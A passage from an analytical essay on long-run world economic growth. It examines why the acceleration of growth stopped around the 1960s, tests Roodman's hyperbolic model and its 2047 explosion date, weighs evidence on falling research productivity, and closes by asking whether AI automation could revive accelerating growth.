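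The acceleration stopped closer to 1970 than to 1960. In the World Bank's series, population growth peaked at 2.1% in 1963 and stayed above 2% until 1971. Roodman's GWP series grew fastest in 1964, by 7.3%. Income per person rose by 5.2% that year, a rate the world has matched only in 2021, when it was recovering from the pandemic.

The first section's table doesn't show this break because it uses longer periods. Growth appears to accelerate there, from 2.4% a year between 1913 and 1960 to 3.7% between 1960 and 2019, but the earlier period includes two world wars and the Great Depression, and the fast 1960s raise the later average.

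The partial recovery after 2000 depends on how economists add up countries' output. Roodman's figures adjust for price differences, which gives more weight to poorer countries such as China and India. The World Bank series in FRED's *Constant GDP per capita for the World* uses market exchange rates, which give those countries less weight. Combined with the population figures, it shows GWP growing almost exactly exponentially, by 3.0% or 3.1% a year in every decade from the 1980s to the 2010s, and then by 2.5% a year from 2019 to 2024.

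### How the loop broke

In Kremer's model, better technology fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The first link failed when countries went through the demographic transition, in which death rates fall and birth rates later fall too, usually after some decades.

Population growth speeds up when death rates fall before birth rates do. *World Population Growth Rates*, a US Census Bureau page, says growth rose from about 1.5% in 1950–51 to over 2% in the early 1960s because mortality fell, and later declined because people married later and used more effective contraception. The last acceleration before the break therefore came from people living longer, not from larger families. It could not have continued for long, because death rates can only fall so far.

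Women had more than five children on average in the 1960s and now have about 2.3, according to Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024). The world currently gains 69 million people a year, the difference between 132 million births and 63 million deaths. In Roodman's figures, it also gained 69 million in 1966, when the population was 3.4 billion, compared with 8.3 billion now.

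In the earlier example, where λ and β in the idea production function are both 1, each doubling of technology in the Malthusian world made ideas twice as hard to find but raised the population eightfold, so technology grew four times as fast. If the population stays the same when technology doubles, ideas still become twice as hard to find, so technology grows half as fast.

The United Nations expects the world's population to stop growing this century. Its 2024 projections, which the UN Population Division still listed as its flagship report in October 2026, show a peak of just under 10.3 billion in 2084 and a decline to about 10.2 billion by 2100 (United Nations, 2024). That 2100 figure is 700 million lower than the UN expected a decade earlier. The 2019 edition, which Roodman used, showed the population at 10.9 billion in 2100 and still rising. The 2022 edition was the first to show a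 peak before 2100. The projections may change again, but recent editions have moved towards an earlier and lower peak.

### Alexander's cancelled singularity

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander popularised this explanation in a 2019 essay, *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*. He credits Paul Christiano with most of the essay's good ideas.

Alexander plots how long the world economy took to double against the number of years before 2020, on logarithmic scales. Up to about 1960, the points lie close to a straight line that reaches a doubling time of zero in the early twenty-first century. After 1960, doubling times stop falling. He attributes this to the population leaving its hyperbolic path at about the same time.

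He also argues, following Christiano, that total output stayed on the same curve through the industrial revolution. By about 1650, in his account, technology in England was improving faster than the population was growing, so the gains began to raise incomes. Machines then made up for some of the missing people, because someone with a tractor can do the work of many. But tractors can't invent anything, so they did not restore the loop.

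The explanation based on falling birth rates gets the mechanism right, but its timing doesn't match the decade figures. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, GWP growth fell by about 2 percentage points while population growth fell by only about 0.2, so nearly all of the slowdown came from slower growth in income per person. Falling birth rates can't have caused that by reducing the number of inventors, because a child not born in 1970 would not have been old enough to invent anything until about 1990.

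Population growth doesn't explain the next four decades either. It fell from 1.7% a year in the 1980s to 0.9% after 2019, but GWP growth hardly changed, because income per person grew faster. Other forces must have affected growth from decade to decade. Western Europe and Japan were catching up with the United States in the 1950s and 1960s, oil prices jumped in the 1970s, and China and India later began to grow quickly.

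These objections don't refute the account, which is meant to explain why growth stopped accelerating, not each rise and fall. A temporary boom could have pushed growth up to 5% in the 1960s, but growth could have kept climbing only if the number of inventors had grown faster and faster, and nothing was causing that. The demographic transition is a good explanation for why growth didn't recover after the 1970s drop, but a poor one for the drop itself.

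Alexander's graph also exaggerates how sudden the break was. On a hyperbolic curve, the doubling time is proportional to the years remaining until the explosion date, so the points form a straight line only if the graph counts back from that date. Alexander counts back from 2020, so the period from 1960 to 2010 runs from 60 years before that date to 10, a sixfold change that takes up a lot of space on a logarithmic scale. If he had counted back from 2100, the same period would run from 140 years to 90, and the recent points would bunch together and look much closer to the line. The decade figures don't depend on this choice, and they also show that growth stopped rising.

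Alexander describes growth after 1960 as a constant 2%. That is about right for income per person, but GWP has grown at least 3% a year in every period in the table.

### Checking the 2047 curve

Roodman's median explosion date of 2047 is based on data up to 2019, so it reflects the slowdown. If the world is on that curve, the growth rate should be 1 / (B × years left) by the years-left rule. The table uses a B of 0.55.

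| Period | Growth per year on the 2047 curve | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1950–60 | 2.0% | 4.7% |
| 1960–70 | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 1970–80 | 2.6% | 3.8% |
| 1980–90 | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 1990–2000 | 3.6% | 3.1% |
| 2000–10 | 4.4% | 3.9% |
| 2010–19 | 5.8% | 3.6% |
| 2019–25 | 7.6% | 3.0% |
| 2026 | 8.7% | 3.1% (forecast) |

In 2019, growth was already less than half the rate on the curve. The IMF's October forecast for 2026 was 3.1%, a little over a third of the rate on the curve. *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) had also forecast 3.1%, and the July update lowered this to 3.0%, as Australian Industry Group (2026) reported.

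Growth of 3% in 2019 implied an explosion around 2080, and growth of 3.1% in 2026 implies one around 2085. The implied date would stay fixed if growth were hyperbolic and move a year later every year if growth were exponential. It has moved about five years in the seven years since 2019, which is close to the exponential case.

We can also test the growth equation without using a date. In 2025, GWP was about 10.4 times its 1960 level. With B at 0.55, the growth rate should have risen by a factor of 10.4^0.55, or about 3.6, but it fell.

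The date of 2047 comes from a version of Roodman's model that uses one observation per decade after 1950. He also fitted the model with every year since 1950, which gave a B of 0.43 and a median date of 2073. That curve implies slower growth, but still about 5% economic growth in 2026. For population alone, his median explosion date is 2175. That curve implied population growth of 1.1% a year in 2019, almost exactly the actual rate. By 2026 the implied rate rises to 1.2%, while actual growth has fallen to 0.8%.

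All these comparisons leave out the large random shocks in Roodman's model. His fitted constants imply that, at the economy's present size, a typical shock changes a single year's growth by about 10 percentage points. Over six years, the typical effect on average annual growth would be about 4 points. Actual growth between 2019 and 2025 was 4.6 points below the curve, which is not surprising if the model is right.

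But actual growth has varied much less than the model allows. From 1950 to 2025, no year was below −3% or above 8%, which would be very unlikely if shocks of 10 percentage points were typical. The shocks are this large because the model uses them to account for plagues, the industrial revolution and everything else the curve misses. They make the model hard to refute with a few years of data, but they describe the modern economy poorly.

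### Shortfall, end or pause

The 2047 date is easiest to defend if the shortfall in growth is temporary. In the 1950s and 1960s, the economy grew more than twice as fast as the curve, and slow growth since then may only have used up that lead. Compared with a curve that has a B of 0.55 and an explosion in 2047, the world economy in 2025 was still about 11% ahead if the curve starts from actual GWP in 1950, and about 14% behind if it starts from actual GWP in 1960. The size of the economy is therefore still roughly compatible with the curve, even though its growth rate is not.

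The current slowdown is much longer than earlier ones when measured in doublings of output, which matter more than years because growth in the model depends on the size of the economy. Output has doubled more than three times since 1960, whereas it less than doubled during the first millennium CE, when growth also slowed before later recovering. In earlier slowdowns, better harvests still led to more people, so the feedback loop could restart.

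Further data will test the idea that the shortfall is temporary sooner than the other explanations. Growth would have to reach 10.7% in 2030 to match the curve. Several years of growth well above the 5% of the 1960s would support this explanation, while another decade at about 3% would leave little reason to believe it.

The pattern may instead have ended permanently. Growth has not accelerated for sixty years, and demographers can directly observe a cause. Birth rates have fallen on every continent, and the UN does not expect them to recover enough to keep world population from peaking. This reading would be wrong if richer people began having larger families again, or if world growth rose above its 1960s peak and stayed there.

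Jones extends this reading to a population that shrinks forever, using the same idea production function. Suppose λ and β are both 1, so that each person adds the same absolute amount to technology each year. If technology is now growing at 1% a year and the population shrinks by 1% a year, all the years that people will ever live from now on add up to 100 years of today's population, which is just enough to double technology. Technology would level off at that point because almost no one would be left to produce ideas. Its growth rate would fall from 1% to about 0.2% a year after a century.

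In general, the highest level that technology can reach is

A_max = A_now × (1 + β × g / (λ × n))^(1/β)

where g is technology's current growth rate and n is the rate at which the population shrinks. Living standards stop rising as technology approaches this ceiling, and total output falls with the number of people. A population that levels off has no such ceiling. With a constant population and β at 1, technology improves by the same amount every year, so its percentage growth fades but never ends.

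The height of the ceiling depends mostly on how fast the population shrinks. In the example above, technology can still improve elevenfold if the population shrinks by 0.1% a year. The UN projects that the population will fall by about 1% in total between 2084 and 2100, so this model gives no reason to expect growth to end in this century. The model also assumes that the number of researchers falls in proportion to the population, though a country can spend a long time raising the share of its people who do research before it reaches a limit.

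The record since 1960 only partly supports the view that the acceleration ended permanently. Growth in income per person rose as population growth halved after the 1980s, but it should have fallen if fewer new people immediately meant less innovation. Catch-up growth in poorer countries can explain this without any acceleration at the frontier, and so can the delay between births and inventions. Most of the slowdown from falling birth rates may still be to come.

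Alexander favours a third reading, in which the acceleration is paused until something replaces population in the feedback loop. He thinks AI could do this, because AI that can do research would let people turn money into researchers again.

The growth record can't show whether the acceleration paused or ended permanently, because growth would be slow in either case until something replaced human researchers. Computers have done a growing share of the world's calculation since 1960, but people have still done the research, and growth has not accelerated. If machines came to do most research and technology still improved no faster, that would be strong evidence against a pause.

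If the acceleration has only paused, 2047 is also irrelevant, because the date of the next acceleration would depend on when machines can replace human researchers and how quickly people can build more of those machines. The gross world product series contains no information about either.

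## Does steady growth in the richest countries undercut the acceleration story?

Most economists who forecast long-run growth start with frontier economies, the most productive countries, which can't grow by copying richer ones. Roodman reports that American income per person has grown a steady 1.7% a year since 1820. Electricity, computers and the internet all arrived in that time, and none of them permanently raised the growth rate. If the leading economy has grown steadily for so long, growth in total world output may have sped up for reasons that have little to do with faster progress.

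### The American record

*The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones 2015) puts growth in American income per person at about 2% a year since 1870. Income per person rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014. It fell by nearly 20% in four years during the Great Depression but passed its previous peak by 1939. Growth averaged 2.06% a year from 1900 to 1950 and 2.16% from 1950 to 2007.

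Growth was slower before 1870, at about 1.4% a year, judging by the blog Nintil's averages of 1.76% since 1800 and 1.95% since 1870. Since 1870, extending the trend has worked well. Someone in 1929 who projected the growth rate since 1870 would have underestimated 2007 income by about 30%, a small error given that income rose more than fivefold between 1929 and 2007.

The sources of American growth were less steady than the total. In Jones's figures, productivity (the part of growth that extra capital and education don't explain) rose by 3.2% a year from 1948 to 1973 and by only 0.8% from 1973 to 1990. Income per person slowed much less, partly because more women took paid jobs, which raised the hours worked per person. The share of people who work can't rise indefinitely, so part of the steadiness may be luck.

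### The leading economy before 1820

Growth at the frontier did accelerate before the United States took the lead. *British Economic Growth and Development* (Broadberry 2022) estimates English and British incomes back to 1086. Britain led the world by the nineteenth century, and the United States had overtaken it by the start of the twentieth. The table combines Broadberry's figures with Jones's.

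| Period | Economy | Growth of income per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1086–1700 | England | 0.13% |
| 1700–1870 | Great Britain | 0.48% |
| 1870–1929 | United States | 1.76% |
| 1929–2007 | United States | 2.23% |

The first row is the weakest. The estimate for 1086 assumes that prices did not change for the next 80 years, and much of the growth before 1700 came from having fewer people. Incomes rose sharply after the Black Death and again after 1650, when the population was flat or falling, which is the opposite of a scale effect, where a larger population speeds up growth.

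Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate productivity separately from population. England had almost the same population and real wages in 1630 as in 1300. Higher productivity would have raised wages for the same number of people on the same land, so Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity had barely changed. From the seventeenth century onwards, wages were higher than before at any given population. They put productivity growth at zero before 1600, about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

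Other estimates differ on the timing. Broadberry finds some growth in income before 1600, while in an older series by the economic historian Gregory Clark, English productivity is no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. But nobody finds anything close to 2% a year before 1800. Growth at the frontier therefore sped up greatly between about 1600 and 1900 and has been roughly constant since.

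Roodman also fitted his hyperbolic model to the frontier, using income per person in France because French records go back so far. The fit gave a scale effect of 0.95 and a median explosion date of 2065, with a standard error of 43 years. But when he ran the fitted model forward from 10,000 BCE, income typically exploded before 6000 BCE. A smooth hyperbola describes the frontier poorly, because the frontier was almost flat for millennia and then changed within a few centuries.

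### How the total can speed up when the leaders don't

World growth is the average of countries' growth rates, weighted by the size of their economies. It can therefore rise when poorer countries start to catch up, even if the richest grow no faster than before.

Suppose the world produces 100 units of output. A rich group of 1 billion people produces 75 of them and a poor group of 5 billion produces the other 25, so the average rich person has 15 times the income of the average poor person. Both populations stay fixed, and the rich group's output grows by 2% a year throughout. The poor group's output grows slowly at first, then quickly as it adopts technology the rich group already has, and then more slowly as less is left to copy.

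| Years | Growth of rich group | Growth of poor group | Poor group's share of output at the end | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 2% | 1% | 21% | 1.8% |
| 20–40 | 2% | 4% | 29% | 2.5% |
| 40–60 | 2% | 6% | 47% | 3.5% |
| 60–80 | 2% | 4% | 56% | 3.0% |
| 80–100 | 2% | 3% | 61% | 2.6% |
| After 100 | 2% | 2% | 61% | 2.0% |

The world growth rate almost doubles and then falls back to 2%, although the rich group's growth never changes. The poor group affects world growth more in later periods because it has become a larger share of the world economy.

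Suppose that a forecaster in year 60 can see only the total. Growth has risen from 1.8% to 3.5% as the economy has become larger, which gives a scale effect of about 0.66 in the growth equation. The rule for the years left then puts the explosion around year 94. But by that year, the total's growth rate has fallen to 2.6% and is still falling.

Much of the acceleration in world output between 1820 and 2019 came from industrial growth spreading to more countries. Jones's figures for western Europe and the United States, adding population growth to growth in income per person, imply that total output in the West grew by about 2.3% a year from 1820 to 1900 and 2.7% from 1900 to 2006. World output grew by 1.4% a year from 1820 to 1913 and 3.1% from 1913 to 2019. The world's growth rate therefore more than doubled, while the West's rose by about 0.4 percentage points.

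This explanation doesn't cover the West's earlier acceleration, because the West had no richer region to copy. Western income per person grew by 0.15% a year between 1500 and 1820 and by 1.24% a year between 1820 and 1900.

### World growth since 1950

The next table compares income per person in the United States, France and the world. The American figures come from Jones and the others from Roodman's data.

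| Period | United States | France | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–73 | 2.5% | 4.0% | 2.9% |
| 1973–95 | 1.8% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| 1995–2007 | 2.1% | 1.7% | 2.7% |

France grew much faster than the United States while it was catching up, rebuilding after the war and adopting American methods, and then slowed to below the American rate. Catch-up in the rest of western Europe and in Japan helped push world growth to its 1960s peak, and catch-up in China and India lifted world growth above the American rate again after 1995.

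The middle period doesn't fit the example, because a total can't grow more slowly than both of its parts. World income per person grew only 1.3% a year from 1973 to 1995, so many poorer countries were falling behind. Population also grew fastest in poor countries, which pulled the world average down even where incomes were rising.

The 2025 growth rates are 1.9% in advanced economies, 4.4% in emerging and developing ones, and about 3.5% for the world, which implies that the second group already produces about 60% of world output. World growth now depends mostly on how long that group can keep growing faster than the rich countries. Roodman writes that "there is only so much catching up to do", but most of these countries are still far from the frontier, so catching up could take decades.

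Because catch-up growth in poorer countries raised the world growth rate, the 5% growth of the 1960s is poor evidence that the frontier was accelerating towards explosive growth, and the 3% growth since then overstates how fast the world can keep growing if nothing changes at the frontier.

### Total output and output per person

The steady 1.7% is growth in income per person, but the hyperbolic model describes total output, which also depends on population. American population growth fell about fourfold between the 1820s and the 2010s, so growth in total US output fell from about 4.6% a year to 2.4%, while the economy became several hundred times larger.

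Americans use ideas from everywhere, so the relevant population in the growth equation is the world's. It would be unfair to test the theory on the United States alone, where the equation, with a scale effect of 0.55, implies that growth should have become more than thirty times faster.

A fairer test compares frontier growth with world population, which rose nearly sixfold between 1870 and 2014. In Kremer's simplest model, technology's growth rate is proportional to population, so frontier growth should also have risen nearly sixfold, from about 2% to more than 10% a year. It hardly rose, so that version of the model does not describe modern growth.

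A version of the acceleration story in which ideas get harder to find can be consistent with steady growth. In the idea production function, a sixfold rise in the number of people leaves growth unchanged if each idea has become six times as hard to find. American income rose about 17-fold over the same period. If we use income to measure technology and set λ to 1, the difficulty parameter, β, has to be about 0.6. It has to be higher if the number of researchers grew faster than the population, and most economists think that faster growth in researchers is the main reason economic growth stayed steady.

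Steady growth in the richest countries is therefore compatible with the theory behind the long acceleration. But the simplest version of that theory requires a larger world population to speed up progress automatically, and the steady growth shows that this no longer happens.

### Which record to extend

The disagreement is about which part of history should guide a forecast. Those who expect 2% growth to continue point out that the last 150 years are the best-measured period, and the only one with research laboratories, mass education and modern companies. Jones writes that projecting 2% growth forward has worked very well historically, and notes that all the main modern theories of growth aim to explain this fact.

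He also calls the stability of frontier growth misleading when set against earlier history, and he thinks theory gives reasons why future growth could be slower or faster. Roodman goes further. He finds no simple theory for steady growth, so he can't rule out that it is a century-long deviation from acceleration or the start of a decline. He quotes Robert Solow's warning that the steady state is a good place for growth theory to start but "may be a dangerous place for it to end".

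The 150-year record of steady growth covers just over 1% of the time since 10,000 BCE but about 40% of the doublings in world output. In a model where growth depends on the size of the economy, doublings are a better measure than years, so the modern record deserves much more weight than its length in years suggests.

Forecasts based on steady growth and on a hyperbolic curve can both be far off. In 1820, someone who extended the West's growth over the previous three centuries would have predicted an income per person of about $1,640 in 2006. The actual figure was $26,200, about 16 times higher. Extending steady growth works well until conditions change. The hyperbolic curve allows for large accelerations, but it has predicted growth far above the actual rate in recent decades.

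Forecasts of steady growth and of another acceleration both rest on assumptions that the growth record can't confirm. People who expect 2% growth to continue must assume that the forces behind it will last, even though population growth is slowing and the share of people who work or do research can't rise forever. They must also assume that no change as large as the industrial revolution is coming. People who expect another acceleration must assume that the steady period is an interruption and that the old feedback loop can restart, even though richer people no longer have more children.

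In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, offers one explanation for both the acceleration and the steady growth that followed. He also attributes the end of the acceleration to the demographic transition, and dates the break to the late nineteenth century. That is decades before world growth peaked, but it fits the richest countries, where birth rates fell first. If he is right, 2% is the better forecast as long as people do the work and the research, and the longer record becomes relevant again only if output can once more increase the supply of workers.

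Growth in the richest countries best distinguishes between the two views. A rise in world growth alone would be weak evidence, because catch-up by poorer countries can produce it. The highest average in Jones's table of American growth is 2.55% a year, for 1995 to 2001, so growth in income per person above 3% for a decade or more would be strong evidence of a new acceleration. A shorter rise could be an ordinary boom like that one, after which growth fell to 1.72% for six years. The case for continued 2% growth would become stronger if AI came into wide use and American growth stayed in its usual range, while emerging economies slowed as they became richer. Growth well below 1.5% for several decades would count against both forecasts.

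## Do falling returns to research show that acceleration is over?

Growth in the richest countries has stayed near 2% a year while the number of people doing research has multiplied, probably because each researcher now adds much less to growth than before. If research keeps getting harder, a larger world may no longer grow faster, and the long acceleration may be over for good.

The main evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The detailed figures here are from the 2017 working paper and differ slightly from the published ones.

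### Measuring research productivity

Bloom and colleagues start from a simple piece of accounting:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × research effort

Research productivity is growth divided by research effort. For the United States, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures growth in technology by total factor productivity. It bases effort on national spending on "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but includes software, books, music and films. Dividing this spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college gives the number of researchers the money could hire. Wages rise as technology improves, so without this step the growth in spending would exaggerate the growth in effort. The step also adjusts for talent, because less able researchers earn less and so count for less.

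On this measure, American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year. Productivity growth fell by a little under half over the same period, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41, or by half about every 13 years. The country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

The economy-wide figure could mislead if the number of products grows too. When twice as many researchers work on twice as many products, each product gets the same research effort as before, and that research might be as productive as ever. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at individual technologies.

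### Chips, crops and medicine

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, or 35% growth a year. Bloom and colleagues added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment manufacturers, and found that the research effort behind this steady growth rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Other ways of counting the industry's research give increases of 8-fold to 26-fold.

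Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat on American farms have grown by about 1.5% a year since 1960, while research on improving the seeds has grown much faster. The one exception is cotton, where research became slightly more productive if work on pesticides and other crop protection is also counted.

Progress in medicine is harder to measure. The number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend from 1970 to 2015, although drug companies' research effort rose ninefold. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues compared the years of life saved by better survival with the number of published clinical trials. Each published trial was associated with more than 8 years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over 1 in 2006. The figure had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, so research in a field can get easier before it gets harder.

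| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Difficulty parameter β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | 12-fold | 4.5 |
| Cotton, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | 2.5 |
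| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | – |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | – |

These technologies might be unusual, so Bloom and colleagues also studied publicly traded companies, using sales growth as a rough measure of new ideas. Among 469 firms they could follow for three decades, research productivity fell about ninefold on average, though it rose in 12% of them.

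Bloom and colleagues calculate β, in the last column of the table, by dividing the yearly fall in research productivity by the yearly growth of technology. For the whole economy, that is about 5% divided by 1.5%. The published estimate is 3.1, which means that each doubling of technology makes the next 1% improvement almost nine times as hard.

Research productivity falls faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, but chips have the lowest β in the table, at 0.2 (7% divided by 35%). Chip technology has doubled more than twenty times since 1971, and each doubling made further progress only slightly harder. Research productivity fell quickly because chips improved so quickly, and firms kept paying for more research because better chips were so valuable.

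### What has kept American growth at 2%

If a given number of researchers produces less growth every year, something else must have sustained growth. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones 2023) splits the 2% annual growth in American income per person since the 1950s into its sources. Its author, Charles Jones, also co-wrote the study with Bloom.

| Source of growth | Percentage points per year | Can it continue indefinitely? |
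|---|---|---|
| More years of schooling | 0.5 | No |
| A larger share of people in work | 0.2 | No |
| A larger share of resources going to research | 0.7 | No |
| Better matching of people to jobs | 0.3 | No |
| Population growth | 0.3 | Only while population grows |

The first four sources are one-off gains. Workers gained almost one extra year of schooling per decade during the twentieth century, and each year raises a worker's output by about 6%. But younger Americans now get hardly any more schooling than the generation before them. Spending on intellectual property rose from about 1% of GDP in the 1930s to more than 6%, and that share can't rise forever. The better matching came largely from opening skilled jobs to women and minorities. White men made up 94% of American doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 and 60% in 2010.

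Only population growth can last, and it accounts for about 15% of the total. Jones concludes that the long-run growth rate could be about 0.3% a year, and lower if population growth keeps slowing.

The drop would take decades. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) gives a formula for how long growth takes to move halfway to its long-run rate. Research and population growth together account for 1 point of growth in the table. If the share of resources going to research stopped rising today and β is 3, the formula implies that this contribution would take about 29 years to fall halfway, to 0.65 points. The share may also keep rising for a long time. Jones points out that China and India each have as many people as the United States, western Europe and Japan combined, and that few people there could contribute to frontier research until recently. Women made up 4% of American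 inventors in 1976 and 12% in 2020.

Some data already fit the prediction. The number of researchers in the United States grew by 3.2% a year from 1981 to 2002 and by 2.1% a year from 2002 to 2014. Productivity growth in American business fell from 1.1% a year before 2003 to 0.6% afterwards, and in manufacturing it fell from 1.6% to 0.4%. But the model predicts a gradual slowdown and this one was abrupt, so slower growth in research is probably only part of the cause.

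### How growth can accelerate while research gets harder

Falling research productivity does not by itself rule out acceleration, because the number of researchers can grow faster than their productivity falls.

In Kremer's model, the scale effect is B = λ − β × z, where λ is the response of ideas to population and z is the fixed factor's share of output. If λ is 1 and β is 3.1, B is positive when z is below 1/3.1, or about 32%.

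The table shows this calculation for several values of z. In each row, technology doubles, which makes a given percentage improvement 8.6 times as hard, and the population then grows until income is back at subsistence.

| Fixed factor's share of output | Growth in population | Growth rate of technology afterwards | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,024-fold | 119 times as fast | 0.69 |
| 20% | 32-fold | 3.7 times as fast | 0.38 |
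| 30% | 10-fold | 1.2 times as fast | 0.07 |
| 33% | 8-fold | 0.93 times as fast | −0.03 |
| 40% | 5.7-fold | 0.66 times as fast | −0.24 |

Kremer thought a third was a generous estimate of land's share, so ancient economies probably met the condition, though perhaps not by much. That conclusion assumes that β was the same in the ancient world as in the United States since 1930, and nobody has measured it for earlier periods. The productivity of cancer research rose before it fell, which suggests that β can change over time.

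Roodman reaches a similar conclusion with his own model, in which only natural resources stay fixed. He calls the contradiction between falling returns and acceleration "somewhat more apparent than real". He assumes that resources receive 10% of output, and if β is below 10, growth is then unstable and the economy either explodes or collapses.

Roodman also re-estimated β, dividing research spending by consumer prices instead of wages, because research in his model uses output in general and not just researchers' time. Wages have risen faster than prices, so this makes research effort grow faster and gives a β of 4.0, still far below his limit of 10. With a β of 4.0, growth is unstable whenever the fixed factor's share is below a quarter.

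### Why this did not help after 1960

Both versions of the condition assume that more output leads to more people. That stopped being true once richer families began having fewer children. With a β of 3.1, keeping technology growth at 1.5% a year requires research effort to grow by about 4.7% a year, and speeding up technology growth requires more. World population growth never went much above 2% a year. The United States increased its research effort by 4.3% a year, mainly by devoting more of its resources to research, which was almost enough to keep growth steady.

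In Roodman's example, capital, population and skills each contribute 30% of output, and resources contribute 10%. If population and skills no longer grow with output, they also act as fixed factors, which raises the fixed share from 10% to 70%. Under his condition, the limit on β then falls from 10 to about 1.4. The β values of 3.1 and 4.0 are both well above this limit, so growth slows down.

Better education might make up for having fewer people. In Roodman's example, advancing technology leads families to have fewer children and educate them more, and the two effects cancel out. If skills could grow with output indefinitely, the limit on β would be about 2.5, still below the estimates. Jones (2022) doubts that skills can grow this way. An extra year of schooling makes a researcher a few percent more productive, but people can't keep adding years of school. For skills to grow exponentially,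 a child whose parents have twice as much education would have to learn twice as much in each hour of class, and Jones finds essentially no evidence of that.

More output can also pay for more research directly. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles*, Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues (2026) model an economy that spends a fixed share of output on research. Better technology makes new ideas harder to find, but it also raises output and so the research budget. Long-run growth in the model still depends on population growth. If ideas get harder to find quickly enough, the economy can swing between periods of high and low innovation. Le Van and colleagues describe the values behind these simulations as a theoretical stress test, not as estimates.

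### How reliable is a β of 3.1?

The estimate of β depends on how much researchers duplicate one another's work. Bloom and colleagues set λ at 1, so twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If duplication is common, λ is lower, and so is β, because the same rise in spending then represents a smaller rise in useful effort. This hardly affects the condition for acceleration, because the limit on the fixed factor's share is λ divided by β, and λ and β fall almost in proportion.

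The choice of data matters more. *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth* (2014) combines technology growth of 1.61% a year with growth in research of 4.2%, which implies a β of about 2.6. Comparing American income with world population gives only about 0.6, because it counts everyone as a potential researcher and attributes all income growth to better technology. The comparison with population is arguably more relevant to whether a larger population would speed up growth, but only if the share of people doing research stays constant, and that share has risen a great deal.

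Productivity growth is also an imperfect measure of new ideas, because it rises when workers move to more productive firms even if nobody invents anything. The effort figure covers only American spending, although Americans use ideas from everywhere. Bloom and colleagues accept these limits but argue that reasonable adjustments could not offset a 23-fold rise in effort. They also note that established firms may do more "defensive" research to protect their market position, which would lower research productivity without ideas becoming harder to find.

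Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* objects that percentage growth need not be the benchmark. With a β of 1, a researcher still adds the same absolute amount to technology every year, so ideas are no harder to find in the ordinary sense. By this measure, chip research has become much easier, since its β is only 0.2. But β is about 3 for the whole economy, so even absolute improvements are getting harder, as Jones (2022) notes.

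Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) make the most direct challenge in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. They argue that Bloom and colleagues observe research and growth but not ideas, assume that ideas turn into growth at a constant rate, and choose the β that fits the data. Fort and colleagues instead measured ideas with patents, which they matched to US Census Bureau records of almost all private American employers from 1977 to 2021. This let them study the step from research to ideas separately from the step from ideas to growth.

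Their data show the familiar pattern, with research spending tripling while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. But patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research rose. So did two measures meant to capture quality, citations by other firms and "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones. When a firm doubled its research spending, its patents rose by about 20% in the late 1970s and about 40% by the 2010s. Patents per dollar fell among companies listed on the stock market, the group that Bloom and colleagues studied, but those companies account for a shrinking share of American patents.

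Fort and colleagues then found that the link between a firm's growth in patents and its growth in sales per worker had not weakened over four decades, but the part of that sales growth per worker not explained by patents and employment had declined, especially after 2002. They suggest that regulation, market structure or weaker benefits from other firms' ideas might be responsible.

Relying on patents weakens this argument, because many inventions are never patented and the standard for granting a patent can change. Fort and colleagues reply that if patents had become less valuable, their link to growth should have weakened. Their results also leave room for ideas to get harder to find in the sense that matters for growth rates. If each patent adds equally to the stock of ideas, patents per unit of research rise whenever β is below 1, but any β above zero still means that a fixed number of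 researchers produces less percentage growth over time. Their evidence therefore conflicts with a β of 3.1 but not with a β of 0.5. If the benefits that firms get from one another's ideas are shrinking, research as a whole produces less growth than before, which is what Bloom and colleagues measured.

A lower β would make another acceleration easier, but it fits the past sixty years poorly. If β is below 1.4, Roodman's model implies that growth should have kept accelerating after 1960 even with a constant population, because more output would have paid for enough extra research and capital. Growth did not accelerate, so either research depends on people more than it does in his model, or something outside the model has held growth back.

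## How could AI make growth accelerate again?

Population stopped driving the old loop when richer families began having fewer children. Machines could take its place, because output can be used to build more machines. If machines could do everything that workers and researchers do, a bigger economy would again be able to do more work and more research, and growth could speed up as it did before.

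Davidson makes this argument with an imaginary example in which a company announces AI robots that can do any task a person can, and more cheaply. Output would then pay for more robots, and the robots would come up with new ideas.

Ordinary machines can't make growth accelerate again, because they need people to use them. If a company keeps handing out laptops, output rises at first, but once every worker has one, another laptop adds almost nothing. A machine that replaces both the laptop and its user avoids this limit.

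Machines can also multiply much faster than people, because their number can grow as fast as investment allows. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, add that developers need to train an AI system only once, while every human worker has to learn a job from scratch. After training, developers can run as many copies of the system as they have computers for.

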